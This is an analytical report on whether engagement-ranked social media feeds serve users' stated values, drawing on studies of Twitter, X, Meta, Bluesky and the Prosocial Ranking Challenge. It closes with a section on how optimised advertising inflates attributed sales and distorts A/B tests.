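If users are identical and tricks take creators no effort, the content people see is on average as good as it would be if the platform ranked by quality itself, but the tricks cancel out the benefit to users. When tricks take more effort, quality falls, because creators keep using them and have less effort left for anything else. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms publish their ranking rules, so that creators waste less effort working out how to game them. This advice assumes that creators will use as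 many tricks as users will tolerate, whether or not the rules are public.

Differences between users can reverse the comparison with random recommendation. Suppose tolerance for tricks, t, is 0.1 for half of users and 0.8 for the other half, so basic content gives them an average benefit of 0.45. A creator makes a piece with a quality of 0.9 and tricks of 0.19, the most the less tolerant half will accept. Its score of 1.09 beats that of a piece with no quality and tricks of 0.8, the most the tolerant half would accept, so everyone sees the first piece. The less tolerant users get no benefit from it, but the tolerant ones get 1.33, and the average of about 0.67 is higher than under random recommendation.

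If t were 5 for the tolerant half, a piece with no quality and tricks of 5 would easily outscore the good one for them, and they would get nothing either. These examples compare single pieces, but creators in the model vary what they make. Immorlica and colleagues construct full cases with two types of user. Engagement ranking beats random recommendation in a case where the types are not too far apart, and loses to it in one where they are far enough apart.

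They also tested one of the model's predictions on survey data from 1,730 Twitter users. If creators use as many tricks as their quality allows, better content should contain more tricks. They treated an author's anger as a trick and the number of likes as a sign of quality, and found correlations between the two of 0.13 in engagement-ranked feeds and 0.09 in chronological ones. This is weak support, since likes are themselves a form of engagement and an angry tweet may get likes without being any better. The model also assumes that people can see the quality and the tricks before they choose, so it leaves out the deception that makes clickbait work.

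### What Twitter's ranking chose

The best direct evidence on what users say they want comes from Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online crowd-working site. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked feed, hiding them from view as it did so. The researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

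The table gives the difference between the two feeds on each measure, in standard deviations of that measure in the chronological feed. A positive number means the measure was higher in the engagement-ranked feed.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
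| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Across all tweets, the ranking gave users a little more of what they said they wanted. Twitter's own experiments had already found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-ranked feed, so the ranking did increase engagement as intended. For political tweets, however, it gave users less of what they said they wanted, and the increase in anger was larger, at 0.75 standard deviations. Readers also felt worse about the other political side after reading tweets from the engagement-ranked feed.

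Milli and colleagues had predicted that this feed would make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test rankings partly on whether users come back. Readers did report more happiness, but they also reported more anger, sadness and anxiety. The results for what the tweets expressed were similar when GPT-4 judged the tweets in place of the readers.

The researchers then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. For each person, they scored roughly twenty tweets, giving a tweet 1 if the person wanted to see others like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-ranked one. However, nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed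 about the same.

In a variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell much further and tweets from the reader's own side didn't take up more of the feed. Both versions drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which engagement ranking had picked, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose from. Nobody used either feed, so trials of alternative rankings with real users are a better guide to how people would respond.

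### Users' values and X's feed

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, examined whether the same platform, by then called X, favoured posts that matched its users' values. In September and October 2024 they surveyed 715 American users about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from the accounts those people followed. They then estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the ranked "For You" feed, and compared the result with each person's priorities.

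People mostly followed accounts that shared their values. The average rank correlation between a person's values and those in the posts available from accounts they followed was 0.30, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The correlation with the values the ranking promoted was −0.15. The ranking favoured posts expressing conformity to rules, security and tradition, and held back posts expressing caring and dependability. Users didn't fully notice this mismatch, as the values they thought the feed promoted were slightly similar to their own.

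The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, Epstein and colleagues found −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans. The finding that X's ranking conflicts with users' values is therefore fairly solid for Democrats but not for Republicans.

The researchers trace the problem to a tension within users as well as to the ranking. People's likes and reposts correlated with their values, at between 0.22 and 0.41, while their replies showed almost no correlation, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but according to code that Twitter published in 2023, the ranking can weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If Democrats often reply to posts they object to, the ranking will show them more such posts, which will draw more replies.

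Stanford's article about the study, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, overstates the finding when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the paper, that pattern appears only for replies, and on average only for Democrats.

The evidence on replies is also thin. It comes from 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, so if 6.8% of those were replies, there were only about 65. Epstein and colleagues accept that the proposed feedback loop still needs a causal test. A post that clashes with someone's values also isn't necessarily unwelcome. Someone who cares about the environment may want to know what opponents of a climate law are arguing, and that person's feed would look misaligned by this measure.

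### Low-quality news

If people reply to what annoys them even without an algorithm, some of the gap must exist before any platform ranks by engagement. One way to check this is to look at links to news sites. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) collected about 11 million posts that linked to news sites. The posts came from X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn, and most were from January 2024. The researchers scored each site by combining ratings from fact-checkers, journalists and academics, which put Reuters and the BBC near the top and Infowars near the bottom.

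Mosleh and colleagues compared posts by the same person, so differences in follower numbers or writing skill could not explain the result. A person's links to the lowest-quality sites got about 7% more likes and reshares than the same person's links to the highest-quality sites. Lower-quality links got more engagement on all seven platforms, including those where most users lean left. The effect was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order, so ranking algorithms can't be the whole explanation. Mosleh and colleagues think users may respond more to novel, negative or moralising material.

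A platform that ranked news purely by likes and reshares would therefore slightly favour worse sources. But the 7% difference is small, and seems to arise mostly because well-known papers such as the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* get unusually little engagement, not because poor sites get unusually high engagement. High-quality news still received more engagement in total, because people posted far more of it. On X, the one platform with figures for views, a person's low-quality links also got more views, but the relationship was only a fifth as strong as for engagement. It may have been weaker because of how X ranks posts, or because people who reshare poor news have few followers.

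The study measures the reliability of whole sites rather than individual articles, and leaves out Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. It also can't show what readers wanted. Some may have liked a post from an unreliable site believing it was true, and would be sorry to learn otherwise, while others may just have enjoyed it.

### What people choose to follow

Two studies found that engagement ranking changes what users see in ways that their choice of accounts can't explain. Milli and colleagues used the chronological feed as their baseline, since it contains only accounts that the person chose to follow. Epstein and colleagues controlled for that choice more tightly, by looking only at which posts from followed accounts the ranking promoted. These controls matter because defenders of engagement ranking can argue that users fill their own feeds. On YouTube, for example, many people suspected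 that recommendations led viewers to extreme channels, but later studies found that viewers often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites.

Those choices depend partly on the ranking, though. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial with 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023. Each person was paid to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became more likely to follow conservative accounts. Afterwards, even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from such accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had not switched. The chronological baseline in other studies therefore reflects some of the ranking's influence, and comparisons with it may understate the ranking's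 full effect.

The trial also gives no sign that increased engagement brought users a matching benefit. Switching to the ranked feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, but neither switching to it nor switching away from it had a significant effect on subjective wellbeing. However, general questions about wellbeing may miss a modest improvement or decline in one part of someone's day.

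### The Meta election experiments

Academics and staff at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran earlier experiments on the two platforms that are often cited as evidence that ranking does little harm. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved a sample of consenting users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. Those users spent much less time on the platforms but showed no detectable change in political attitudes or polarisation. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, related experiments that cut reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources didn't change attitudes either. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, takes the project's four papers as evidence that changing feed algorithms can reduce polarisation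 only to a limited extent.

The changes in content are at least as relevant here as the null results on attitudes. The chronological feed contained more political material and more from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil material on Facebook. Meta's ranking therefore did better than a chronological feed in two respects, at least for people who wanted less politics and more reliable sources. So the results from Twitter don't apply to every platform, and a chronological feed isn't necessarily closer to what people want.

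The null results on attitudes don't show whether users were getting what they wanted, since a feed can waste people's time without changing their politics, or change their politics with posts they were glad to read. Gauthier and colleagues suggest why turning a ranking off might have no political effect even if turning it on had one. In their trial, people who moved to X's ranked feed shifted towards conservative positions on policy and current events by about 0.12 standard deviations, while people who moved away from it didn't shift back. Accounts that people had followed because of the ranking stayed in their feeds after they left it. Neither group changed in party allegiance or in hostility between parties, which agrees with the Meta results. However, the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the contrast.

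None of these experiments can detect the effect in the clickbait model, because they change the feeds of a few thousand people while creators keep writing for everyone else. If engagement ranking changes what people post, both groups in each experiment see the changed content, so comparing them can't reveal the effect.

### Can surveys and repeat visits settle the matter?

Most of the evidence against engagement ranking depends on what people say, and economists have traditionally trusted what people do more. Survey respondents lose nothing by answering inaccurately, and they may answer in ways that make them look good. In the study by Milli and colleagues, participants also answered repeated questions about some twenty tweets, and fatigue may have made them careless, although the researchers excluded anyone who failed attention checks. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter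 users overall.

The users' answers look more like ordinary partisan taste than an attempt to impress the researchers. People who mainly wanted to look good would probably have asked for more tweets from the other side and less hostility towards everyone. Instead, they asked for fewer tweets from the other side and kept the tweets attacking it. They also didn't reject the ranking wholesale, since they liked its tweets slightly better overall. They may still be wrong about which posts would serve them best.

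Defenders of engagement ranking can also point out that people keep coming back. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, this is some evidence of benefit, because a user whose reflective side correctly foresees what a visit will be like returns only if it is worth more than the alternative. But a user who gains 1 from a session returns just as one who gains 20 does, so repeat visits don't show how much users are missing. Even the evidence of some benefit fails if people misjudge how long they will stay. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had agreed to stop using social media didn't appear less happy, and some appeared happier. These results are hard to explain if every visit had been worth the time.

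People may also be less likely to return to a service that caters to their impulses. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed them more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. If that holds on large platforms, a company that ranks by immediate engagement may lose some future visits.

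## Can feeds be ranked by what people value without losing them?

To rank posts by what people value, a platform would first have to find out what they value. Milli and colleagues built their simulated feed by asking each person about roughly twenty tweets, but nobody will answer questions about every post they scroll past. Researchers have proposed inferring value from behaviour, testing whether people love things they wouldn't normally be shown, and favouring posts that opposing groups both like. Platforms have little reason to adopt any of these methods if users then leave.

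### Inferring value from behaviour

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli and colleagues replace the usual weighted sum of clicks, likes and replies with an estimate of how likely the user is to value an item, given everything the user did with it. They tie value to one explicit signal, the *anchor*. On Twitter they chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on something they value. They decided against likes as the anchor because people also like a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation.

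Suppose users press the button on 1% of the notifications they don't value. If they press it on 0.1% of the notifications they have liked, a tenth of liked notifications must be unwanted, so a liked notification has a 90% chance of being valued. If they press it on 0.7% of the notifications they have clicked, a clicked notification seems to have only a 30% chance of being valued. But people often click to find out what a notification is about, and once they know, they are more likely to press the button. If they press it on 2% of the unwanted notifications they click, only 35% of clicked notifications are unwanted, so a clicked notification has a 65% chance of being valued.

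Milli and colleagues encountered this problem in three days of data on Twitter notifications. When their model ignored the connection between clicking and pressing the button, a click implied a 32% chance that the user valued the notification, below the 50% they had assumed for notifications in general. When the model included that connection, the figure was 65%, compared with 77% for watching a video, 84% for following a link and 93% for replying.

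These figures depend on the bold assumption that users valued none of the notifications Twitter sent at random and half of those an algorithm picked. The researchers compared the two groups to estimate how much more often people click on notifications they value. They call the assumption a rough heuristic, and warn that if the algorithm was tuned for clicks, people may have clicked more on its choices for reasons other than value. The model would then count some clickbait as valuable. The 93% for replies is also hard to reconcile with the later finding by Epstein and colleagues that replies on X barely track users' values. Milli and colleagues checked that their estimates were in a sensible order, but didn't compare them with survey answers or report how people responded to a feed ranked this way.

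### Testing for hidden favourites

A user's behaviour can't reveal much about how they value kinds of content they have never seen. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) model a platform that shows two items on each visit, and the user takes the better one or neither. In their main example, popular items are worth 1 on average to every user, and taking neither is worth 0. Niche items are worth −1 to most users but a great deal to a few fans. If one user in 1,000 is a fan, niche items are worth 999 to that fan, so their average value across all users is 0. Each value also has a random part, so people don't always make the same choice.

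A user shown two popular items takes one on 84% of visits, but a user who isn't a fan of niche items takes something on only 76% of visits when shown one popular and one niche item. When fans are rare enough, a platform that maximises engagement will therefore never show niche items. It gains almost nothing from pleasing a fan, because an item worth 999 to them still counts as one click.

Besbes and colleagues propose a policy called PEAR, which starts by showing one popular item and one niche item. After each choice, it updates the probability that the user is a fan of the niche. If that probability falls below its starting value, PEAR switches to showing two popular items. Fans almost always choose the niche item, so one refusal is enough to end the test. Other users see the mixed pair about 1.1 times on average, while fans keep getting niche items for as long as they use the platform.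 The more a platform values future visits, the less it loses by testing. The table compares PEAR with a policy of showing only popular items, in the case where fans are extremely rare.

| Visits the platform effectively plans for | Change in engagement | Change in value to users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 10 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 100 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 1,000 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

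Nearly all of the gain goes to the fans, and its size depends on the assumption that rarer fans love niche items more. If niche items were worth 10 instead of 999 to one user in 1,000, the average gain would be under 1%. If fans were more common, there might be no conflict. With one fan in 100 users and 100 visits to plan for, the test would raise engagement because fans would take something on almost every visit, so even a platform interested only in engagement would have reason to run it.

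The model also assumes that people really like whatever they choose. If a niche item were moreish, in Kleinberg and colleagues' sense, PEAR would count people as fans when they just couldn't resist it.

### Posts that both sides approve of

*Bridging-based ranking* favours posts that win approval from groups who usually disagree. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans like post A, while 45% of each group like post B. If the audience is evenly split, 50% like A and 45% like B, so ranking by likes puts A first. A bridging ranker can instead score each post by its approval in the group that likes it less. A then scores 10% and B scores 45%, so B ranks first.

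This addresses hostility more directly than it addresses what each user wants. A feed full of posts like B might improve relations between the parties but please its readers less, since people in the 2023 Twitter study were content to keep tweets attacking the other side.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the top posts in their feeds and could reorder, remove or add to them. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five rankings or to a control group with the platform's usual ranking. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election. Three of the alternative rankings came from a competition with academic judges, and the researchers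 chose the other two.

- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that Google's classifiers scored highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also moved down insults, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of posts with surprising ones, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
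- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both average Democrats and average Republicans to value.
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed.

Despite the names, only *Diverse Approval* ranks posts as in the example of posts A and B. The two Uprank rankers score a post on its wording, regardless of who approves of it.

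The main outcome was *affective polarisation*, how much more people like their own party's supporters than the other party's. The researchers also asked whether people had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen something they thought bad for the world. They combined the answers into an index of experience, the trial's closest measure of actual usefulness. The table shows changes relative to the control group, with asterisks marking results that are significant at the 5% level.

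| Ranker | Polarisation (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
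| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

Overall, polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees, from a typical 40 or so. Stray and colleagues equate this with reversing two and a half years of the long-run rise in American polarisation, though the 1.5-degree change alone is not statistically significant at the 5% level. About half of the improvement seems to have come from people cooling towards their own party rather than warming to the other.

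Participants also reported slightly more trust in people in general. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about the other party's support for it.

Reported experiences worsened by more, in standard deviations, than polarisation improved. *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* account for most of this. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that bad news upsets people, that posts contradicting their beliefs are unpleasant, and that the inserted posts may have crowded out ones from accounts they cared about. *Add News* had the largest estimated effect on polarisation but the worst effect on experience, so a ranker's effect on one is a poor guide to its effect on the other. The most promising ranker was *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*, which reduced polarisation without a detectable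 loss of experience. *Diverse Approval*, the ranker closest to true bridging, did little to improve either. However, the estimates for individual rankers are too imprecise to order them with confidence.

### Did the rankers sacrifice engagement?

The paper's full title describes reducing polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement". On average, participants spent about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit, counting only desktop use. The reported changes therefore amount to about 7% less time on Facebook, 11% less on Reddit and 11% more on X. Across the three platforms, participants spent 0.19 fewer minutes a day, a drop of about 2% that could be due to chance.

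Stray and colleagues argue that the effects on engagement were small and sometimes positive, so commercial pressure doesn't rule out healthier feeds. The result for X supports them, because outsiders with a browser extension increased use of the platform, which should not have been possible if X's ranking had already maximised it. They also note that users usually take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so a six-month trial should roughly show the lasting effect.

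But extra minutes on X don't compensate the owners of Facebook or Reddit. The paper's title is wrong for those two platforms, and so is the headline of the project's announcement, Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. The abstract makes the more careful claim that bridging content doesn't *necessarily* conflict with the business model.

Even on X, the gain didn't hold for every ranker or every group of users. *Diverse Approval* cut time there by about a sixth. Across the rankers as a whole, the increase came from people who already used X regularly. When the researchers excluded everyone who had spent more than five minutes a week on X before the trial, the increase disappeared and total time across the platforms clearly fell.

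The reported minutes may also not describe all five rankers. On every platform they match the paper's separate figures for the two Uprank rankers to within 0.001 minutes, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, although the reported minutes should cover nearly twice as much data. A simple average of the five rankers' separate results gives −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. These changes are smaller but in the same directions, so the verdict on the title stays the same.

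### Removing hostility from X

A narrower change might keep more of what people like about their feeds. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a similar extension on X with 1,256 people for ten days in summer 2024. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. These posts made up about 11% of what people saw.

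People whose feeds placed flagged posts lower down became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group. In a parallel experiment, people who saw more flagged posts became 2.5 degrees colder. In surveys that appeared as they scrolled, the people whose feeds moved these posts down also reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale. The survey after the experiment showed no difference in emotions.

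Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 degrees is a change in warmth towards the other party alone, whereas Stray and colleagues' 1.5 is a change in the gap between feelings towards the two parties. Stray and colleagues call the two results similar, but their six-month trial probably had a good deal smaller effect on feelings towards opponents.

The 2024 paper reports no significant effect on engagement, but people with the cleaner feed liked 4.15% of posts, against 4.96% in the control group, and reshared 0.46%, against 0.74%. Losses of that size would matter to a platform, but the experiment was too small to distinguish them from chance. *Science* published a later version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people with cleaner feeds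 in that version spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. This makes the increase in X use under *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* more surprising. Its ranker also promoted constructive posts and ran for much longer, but neither experiment can show whether those differences explain the increase.

### Turning down the loudest users on Bluesky

William Brady and colleagues didn't need an extension because they used Bluesky, which lets outsiders build feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how they randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of extreme users and people who post constantly.

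Compared with the chronological feed, engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The feed that reduced the visibility of extreme users contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement-ranked one. After the election, its users also said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-ranked feed did. Engagement ranking didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared.

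Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) suggests that people might not miss the divisive posts, since hardly anyone in the study engaged with them. A small group produces most of these posts and most of the response to them, and engagement ranking then spreads them to everyone else. If this is right, a platform could give that group's clicks less weight with little loss to other users.

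This is better evidence than the Prosocial Ranking Challenge that a different feed can please its users, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers built their own imitation of an engagement-ranked feed, and Meta or X may have tuned theirs to be more enjoyable. The reported gain in enjoyment is relative to that imitation, so dropping engagement ranking alone might have raised enjoyment as much as the new design did. The two university accounts also differ on what the design does. Northwestern University describes it as making toxic posts less likely to appear, while Kellogg Insight describes it as reducing the influence of certain users without moderating content. Finally, Bluesky's users lean left and may not react as Facebook's would.

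### Phones, creators and adoption

Browser extensions can't change feeds in phone apps, where most social media use takes place. Stray and colleagues recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop, but the participants' phones still showed the ordinary feeds. This probably weakened the effect on polarisation. It also makes the time figures harder to interpret, since participants who cut their desktop time on Facebook may have made up for it on their phones, which the extension could not track.

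An extension also can't show how creators would respond, because it changes only a few thousand people's feeds. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation further, as creators adapt to a ranking that rewards constructive posts. Immorlica and colleagues' work on clickbait suggests that some creators would also game the ranking. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge had meant to reward nuance, but dropped its nuance classifier because the scores mostly reflected the length of comments. On a platform that used that classifier, creators could have climbed the ranking by padding their posts.

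A platform could test a new ranking on phones by keeping a random group of users on the old one for a year or more and comparing their satisfaction and rate of leaving with everyone else's. Even this would miss much of the effect on creators, because both groups would see the same creators' posts. To detect that effect, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities whose members mostly read each other's posts.

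Platforms already use bridging in some places. Stray and colleagues note that X's Community Notes, which attaches user-written context to posts, relies on approval from people who usually disagree, and that Meta has used a similar signal to rank comments. Neither use determines which posts appear in the main feed. X was still ranking its main feed by predicted engagement when it published its code in January 2026.

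## What happens when marketing is optimised for audience response?

The companies that rank social media feeds earn most of their money from advertisers, and they use similar predictions to decide who sees each advertisement. An advertiser may credit a campaign with many sales when it caused few of them, and a shopper may buy a product because of a pitch that doesn't match it.

### Sales that would have happened anyway

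Suppose an online shoe shop spends £10,000 showing an advertisement to 100,000 people. Of these, 2,000 buy shoes, and the shop makes £20 on each sale before advertising costs. *Attribution* means crediting a sale to an advertisement that the buyer saw or clicked on. All 2,000 buyers saw the advertisement, so the shop credits the campaign with the full £40,000, an apparent return of 300%.

Now suppose the shop had chosen another 100,000 people at random from the same audience and not shown them the advertisement, and 1,600 of them had bought shoes anyway. The campaign's *incremental effect*, the sales it caused, is then only 400. These are worth £8,000, so the shop has lost £2,000, a return of −20%. The percentage increase in buyers, called *lift*, is 25%.

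A shop without a random comparison group might compare people who saw the advertisement with people who happened not to see it. This can be badly misleading, because platforms show advertisements to the people they think are most likely to respond. If 2,000 in every 100,000 people who saw the advertisement bought shoes, and only 800 in every 100,000 of those who didn't see it did, the advertisement would seem to have raised the purchase rate by 150%.

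Optimisation can widen the gap between the sales attributed to advertising and the sales it causes. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) explains that Facebook chooses each advertisement through an auction, based on the advertiser's bid, the advertisement's quality and the probability that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as buy something. That probability includes purchases the user would make without seeing the advertisement. A system that gets better at finding likely buyers will therefore raise attributed sales, even if many of those buyers would have bought anyway.

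### eBay's search advertisements

The best-known demonstration of this problem comes from eBay, which paid search engines to show its advertisements above their ordinary results. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports experiments in which the company turned some of these advertisements off.

Some of eBay's search advertisements appeared when people searched for eBay by name. Those people were already looking for the site and could click on the free link just below. When eBay stopped buying these advertisements on Yahoo's and Microsoft's search engines, free links recovered 99.5% of the lost clicks. Researchers found no measurable short-term benefit from this kind of advertising.

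eBay also paid for advertisements that appeared when people searched for goods without mentioning eBay. A conventional analysis, which relates sales to advertising spending, estimated the return at more than 4,000%, or about 1,600% after adjusting for differences between regions and dates. eBay then switched the advertisements off in some parts of the United States and left them on elsewhere. This experiment estimated the return at −63%. The advertisements did bring in new and occasional customers, but most of the money went on clicks by regular customers who would have bought from eBay anyway.

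Most advertisers are less famous than eBay and may gain more from search advertising, so the size of eBay's loss is a poor guide to theirs. But they face the same measurement problem, because people who search for a product are often already about to buy it.

### Can better statistics replace an experiment?

Many advertisers try to correct for these differences statistically instead of running an experiment. Gordon and colleagues tested this approach on 663 randomised Facebook trials run between November 2019 and March 2020. In each trial, some users could see the advertisement and others could not, so the true lift was known. The researchers then ignored the group that could not see it and tried to estimate the same lift by comparing users who saw the advertisement with users who could have seen it but did not.

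They tried two methods. *Matching* compares people who had similar chances of seeing the advertisement. *Double machine learning* predicts both who will see the advertisement and who will buy, and uses the predictions to remove differences between the groups. Both methods used more than 5,000 facts about each user, more than advertisers usually have. The table gives the median lift.

| Outcome | Randomised trial | Double machine learning | Matching |
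|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding a product to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as making a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The advertisements worked, but even the better method estimated the median lift for late outcomes at nearly five times the true figure. The 2023 journal version of *Close Enough?* reports a median error of 62 percentage points for these outcomes, where the true median lift was 6%.

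Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. To correct for Facebook's choices, an analyst would need the information available to the system at each auction, which platforms don't usually keep. The methods did better on campaigns aimed at new customers than on those aimed at people who had already shown an interest in the advertiser, perhaps because fewer new customers would have bought without the advertisement. The trials represent large experiments by American advertisers, so other campaigns may have different lifts.

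### Why platforms' A/B tests can mislead

An ordinary A/B test works because it assigns who sees each version entirely at random. An advertising platform randomises only which version each person is eligible to see. Its delivery system then selects which eligible people actually see that version, and it may select different kinds of people for each one. This is called *divergent delivery*.

Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, imagine a landscaper who wants to know whether to promote gardens as beautiful or as good for the environment. Suppose 6% of nature lovers respond to the beauty advertisement and 5% to the environmental one, compared with 2% and 1% of everyone else. Beauty is the better message for both groups. But if the platform shows the beauty advertisement to an audience that is 20% nature lovers, and the environmental one to an audience that is 80% nature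 lovers, the overall response rates will be 2.8% and 4.2%. The landscaper will pick the environmental message, which is worse, and may then print it on leaflets for people the platform would not have chosen.

Braun and Schwartz encountered divergent delivery in 2018, when they tested recruitment advertisements for the City of Detroit on Facebook. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw advertisements for a domestic violence officer and 47.4% of those who saw advertisements for a patrol officer. The difference is small, but Facebook reported few characteristics other than sex, so the researchers couldn't check whether the audiences differed in more important ways.

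*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) used Meta's data to examine 181,890 A/B tests. Most of the researchers work for Meta at least part-time. They compared each test's audiences on basic characteristics and on the numerical profiles Meta uses to target advertising. In 22% of these comparisons, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference.

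They defend divergent delivery as intentional. An advertiser choosing between two campaigns wants to know how each will perform with the audience the platform finds for it, and the test is designed to measure that. This is a good answer for someone who will run the winning campaign on the same platform, but it doesn't help the landscaper with the leaflets.

Burtch and colleagues explain that Meta's A/B tests can't show which campaign causes more sales, because the tests count only attributed results and have no group that sees neither advertisement. A campaign could win by reaching more people who were going to buy anyway.

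Advertisers can reduce divergent delivery by giving both campaigns identical settings and choosing for themselves where the advertisements appear. Burtch and colleagues found no sign of imbalance in tests set up this way, but only three of the 181,890 tests qualified, and a search covering two years found 17 more. Academics have also misunderstood these tests. *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* (2025) finds that marketing studies using them have followed poor practice about as often in recent years as before.

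### A dispute over Meta's reported returns

A platform can also be accused of miscounting the attributed sales. In August 2025 Samujjal Purkayastha, a former product manager at Meta, filed a complaint with a London employment tribunal about Shops ads, which promote goods sold through Meta's own shopping service. PPC Land's *Former Meta employee alleges artificial ROAS inflation for Shops ads* (2025) reports that the complaint alleges Meta inflated the reported return on these ads by 17% to 19% by counting shipping fees and taxes as revenue. AdExchanger's *Meta’s Latest Whistleblower Report; It’s QVC, But A Nightmare Dystopia* (2025) adds that Meta's other ad products, and those of Google and Amazon, exclude taxes and fees.

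Purkayastha also alleges that Meta subsidised the advertisements' bids in auctions without telling advertisers. Such a subsidy would make the product look cheaper and more effective in tests than it would be at full price.

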